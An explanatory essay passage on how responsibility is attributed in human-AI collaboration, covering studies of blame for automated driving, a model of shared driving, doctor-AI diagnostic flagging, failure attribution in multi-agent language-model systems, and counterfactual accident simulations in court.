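Driving studies have produced conflicting results. Carro and Lagnado cite two, from 2021 and 2025, in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers. In a 2020 study, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed drivers more than their automated cars when both had made mistakes. So a general rule such as "people blame the machine" would be a poor design target even for cars.

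### A model of shared driving

Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, built a model that could in principle predict such judgments case by case. Jane and an AI share a car that has to cross a small grid of streets to reach her workplace on time. Jane knows which roads are closed but not which junctions are congested, and the AI knows the reverse. Neither knows about accidents. At some point the AI asks who should drive the rest of the way, and Jane decides. If they arrive late, the model works out responsibility as follows:

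1. It represents what Jane believes. She starts by treating every combination of clear and congested junctions as equally likely, then rules out those that conflict with what she sees. If the AI is driving, she also learns from its route, since a detour suggests congestion.
2. It predicts how each driver would behave. Both usually head in whichever direction they expect to be quickest.
3. It estimates how likely Jane was to make the other choice when the AI asked. The probability of each choice is proportional to *e* raised to the power of 8 times the chance of success that Jane would expect from it.
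4. It simulates the rest of the journey with the other driver many times and counts how often they arrive on time.

Suppose Jane lets the AI drive. If she believed that she had an 80% chance of arriving on time by driving herself and a 40% chance with the AI, the probability that she would have driven herself is 0.96. Letting the AI drive was then a surprising mistake. If she put her own chance at 50%, the probability is only 0.69. The model combines this expectancy with the success rate from step 4:

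Jane's responsibility = *a* + *b* × expectancy + *c* × success rate + *d* × expectancy × success rate,

where the four constants come from fitting the model to people's ratings. The AI's responsibility depends on whether they would have arrived on time without its help, and rises as Jane's falls.

Fifty people rated how responsible Jane and the AI were for 16 late arrivals. For Jane, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.38 for a simple rule based on how long each had driven. For the AI, the simple rule did better, at 0.96 against 0.64. On average, people judged Jane largely by the quality of her decision and the AI by how long it had driven. They held Jane more responsible overall, and a bad decision by her raised her rating without lowering the AI's.

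Whether the other choice would have worked mattered less than the theory suggests. Across eight pairs of journeys that differed only in this respect, Jane's rating was about 6 points higher when the other driver would have arrived on time, but the uncertainty range just included zero. On held-out data, the full model was not clearly better than one that used expectancy alone. Participants also varied widely. The simple rule best fitted 21 of the 50 and the full model only three, so a system that matched the average would match few people's way of judging.

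### Judging each party by what it should have known

Other researchers start from how responsibility ought to work. Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame, described earlier, depends on what an agent believed at the time. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) replace this with what the agent could be expected to know. Their main example is an AI that diagnoses a patient when it is confident and otherwise flags the case for a doctor. They hold that an AI should always consider that asking for help might prevent a mistake.

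To assign responsibility for a mistake, they ask whether the doctor would also have made it.

| Type of mistake | Who is responsible | Number in the X-ray test |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the case and the doctor got it wrong | Doctor | 2 |
| AI did not flag it, but the doctor would have got it wrong too | AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |
| AI did not flag it, and the doctor would have got it right | AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |

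The figures come from a simulation on chest X-rays in which a stronger neural network played the doctor. Under a but-for test, the AI would not be blamed for failing to ask for help in the 83 cases where asking would have made no difference. Qi and colleagues still hold it responsible, because it should not have been so confident.

In practice, the rule depends only on whether the AI flagged the case. The counterfactual about the doctor separates the second row from the third, but responsibility falls on the same parties in both. A rule this simple helps by directing attention to the flagging, which the designers can change, and by avoiding the presumption, which people made in the loan experiments, that the person was at fault. It could still be unfair to a real doctor who received hundreds of flagged images in a shift, a situation that a neural network can't represent.

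### Finding the agent that broke the run

Companies also run teams of language-model agents that pass work to one another. When a run fails, an engineer needs to know what to repair. Researchers call the search for the source of the failure automated failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Since an agent may act many times in a run, a method can identify the right agent without identifying the right step.

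For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in failed runs from 127 systems and explained their choices. Human causal judgments are therefore the design target for methods built to score well on this dataset. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method found the agent in 53.5% of cases and the step in only 14.2%. Those figures come from models at least a year and a half old, so current ones may well do better.

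A more recent method looks for abnormality first, much as people do. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a detector to recognise unusual runs, then passes the suspicious parts to a language model. Across six existing methods, this improved accuracy by 11.2% for identifying the responsible agent and 7.7% for identifying the faulty step. It could still overlook a fault present in every run, such as an agent whose permissions are always too broad.

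Reading a log cannot establish what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, but engineers can rerun software agents, which they can't do with bank employees. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent redo one step of a failed run, lets the run continue, and measures how much the results change. If a run fails 90% of the time when repeated unchanged, but only 30% of the time when the planner redoes its second step, that step probably mattered. Everything after the changed step also runs again, so a later agent may do better by chance, and the method includes a rule to correct for this.

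Like the but-for test, replaying a run with one step corrected at a time finds no cause in disjunctive cases, such as when two agents each make an error that is enough to ruin the run. *Causal Agent Replay* handles such interactions by estimating Shapley values, which average the effect of each correction over every order in which an engineer could make them. In this example, whichever correction comes second rescues the run, so each agent gets half the responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's pivotality score would also be 1/2 for each. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) instead uses replay to look for the smallest sets of repairs, which are probably more useful to an engineer than each agent's share.

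*Causal Agent Replay* was accurate on artificial failures with known causes, which are a better test than agreement with annotators but an easier one than real failures. In November 2026, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* argued that nobody should attribute a failure to an agent's history without running the alternative, and proposed moving towards a reporting standard, under which an explanation that merely sounded right to people would not be enough.

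### Simulated alternatives in court

A court may need to know whether a car crash would have happened if the driver had not been speeding. *When AI meets counterfactuals* (Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI models that would address such questions by reconstructing an accident in 3D from evidence such as camera footage and then simulating alternatives. An earlier version, *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models*, notes that the separate techniques existed in 2023 but that no single system combined them.

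Whether driving more slowly would have prevented a collision depends on which alternative the model simulates. Suppose a driver is travelling at 40 mph in a 35 mph zone when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. With a one-second reaction time and firm braking, the car needs about 41 metres to stop from 40 mph, 33 metres from 35 mph and 26 metres from 30 mph. At the speed limit the car would still have hit the pedestrian, though more slowly, but at 30 mph it would have stopped in time. If the simulation slowed the car a mile earlier, the pedestrian might have crossed before it arrived. Kirfel and colleagues suggest making the smallest change that satisfies the question, which here means driving at exactly 35 mph from where the limit begins. Where there is no clear limit, the model could use the most normal speed, judged by both statistical and prescriptive norms. Norms would then influence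 causal judgments in court through a setting in the software.

Developers can test a reconstruction by withholding one camera's footage and checking whether the model predicts it. They can't test a counterfactual this way because no camera recorded the alternative. In *Can simulations aid counterfactual reasoning?*, Gan (2025) raises the more basic concern that simulations and counterfactuals follow different logics. A counterfactual keeps the rest of the real world in place, while a simulation contains only what its developers put in.

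The choice of alternatives can also introduce stereotypes. Kirfel and colleagues imagine a teenager who was looking at a phone while crossing the road. The reconstruction should show this, because it happened. But when someone asks whether the teenager could have avoided the accident by behaving differently, the model may rely on a stereotype of careless young people and make the teenager reckless in other ways. The accident might then happen again in the simulation, wrongly suggesting to a jury that looking at the phone made no difference.

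They propose several safeguards. The alternatives should show people as plain figures without age, gender or facial expressions, which would also make the simulation less persuasive than its evidence warrants. Auditors should check whether the model gives some groups more reckless alternatives than others. The simulated behaviour should be reasonable for the place and for the person's abilities, so nobody should expect a pedestrian with limited mobility to jump out of the way. Courts should see several simulations, each labelled with its uncertainty.

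A plain figure hides a stereotype from the jury but does not remove it from the simulated behaviour, so the audits matter more. An auditor might change only the pedestrian's race or gender and compare the results, but *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) warns that such counterfactuals can rest on an incoherent idea of what race and gender are.

Kirfel and colleagues also want both sides to have equal access to the model, so that each can rerun the other's simulation with different assumptions. Equal access would be especially important after a self-driving car crash, because a simulation used in court could repeat any mistake the car's planning software made while driving if it runs on that same software, as CEMA's does.
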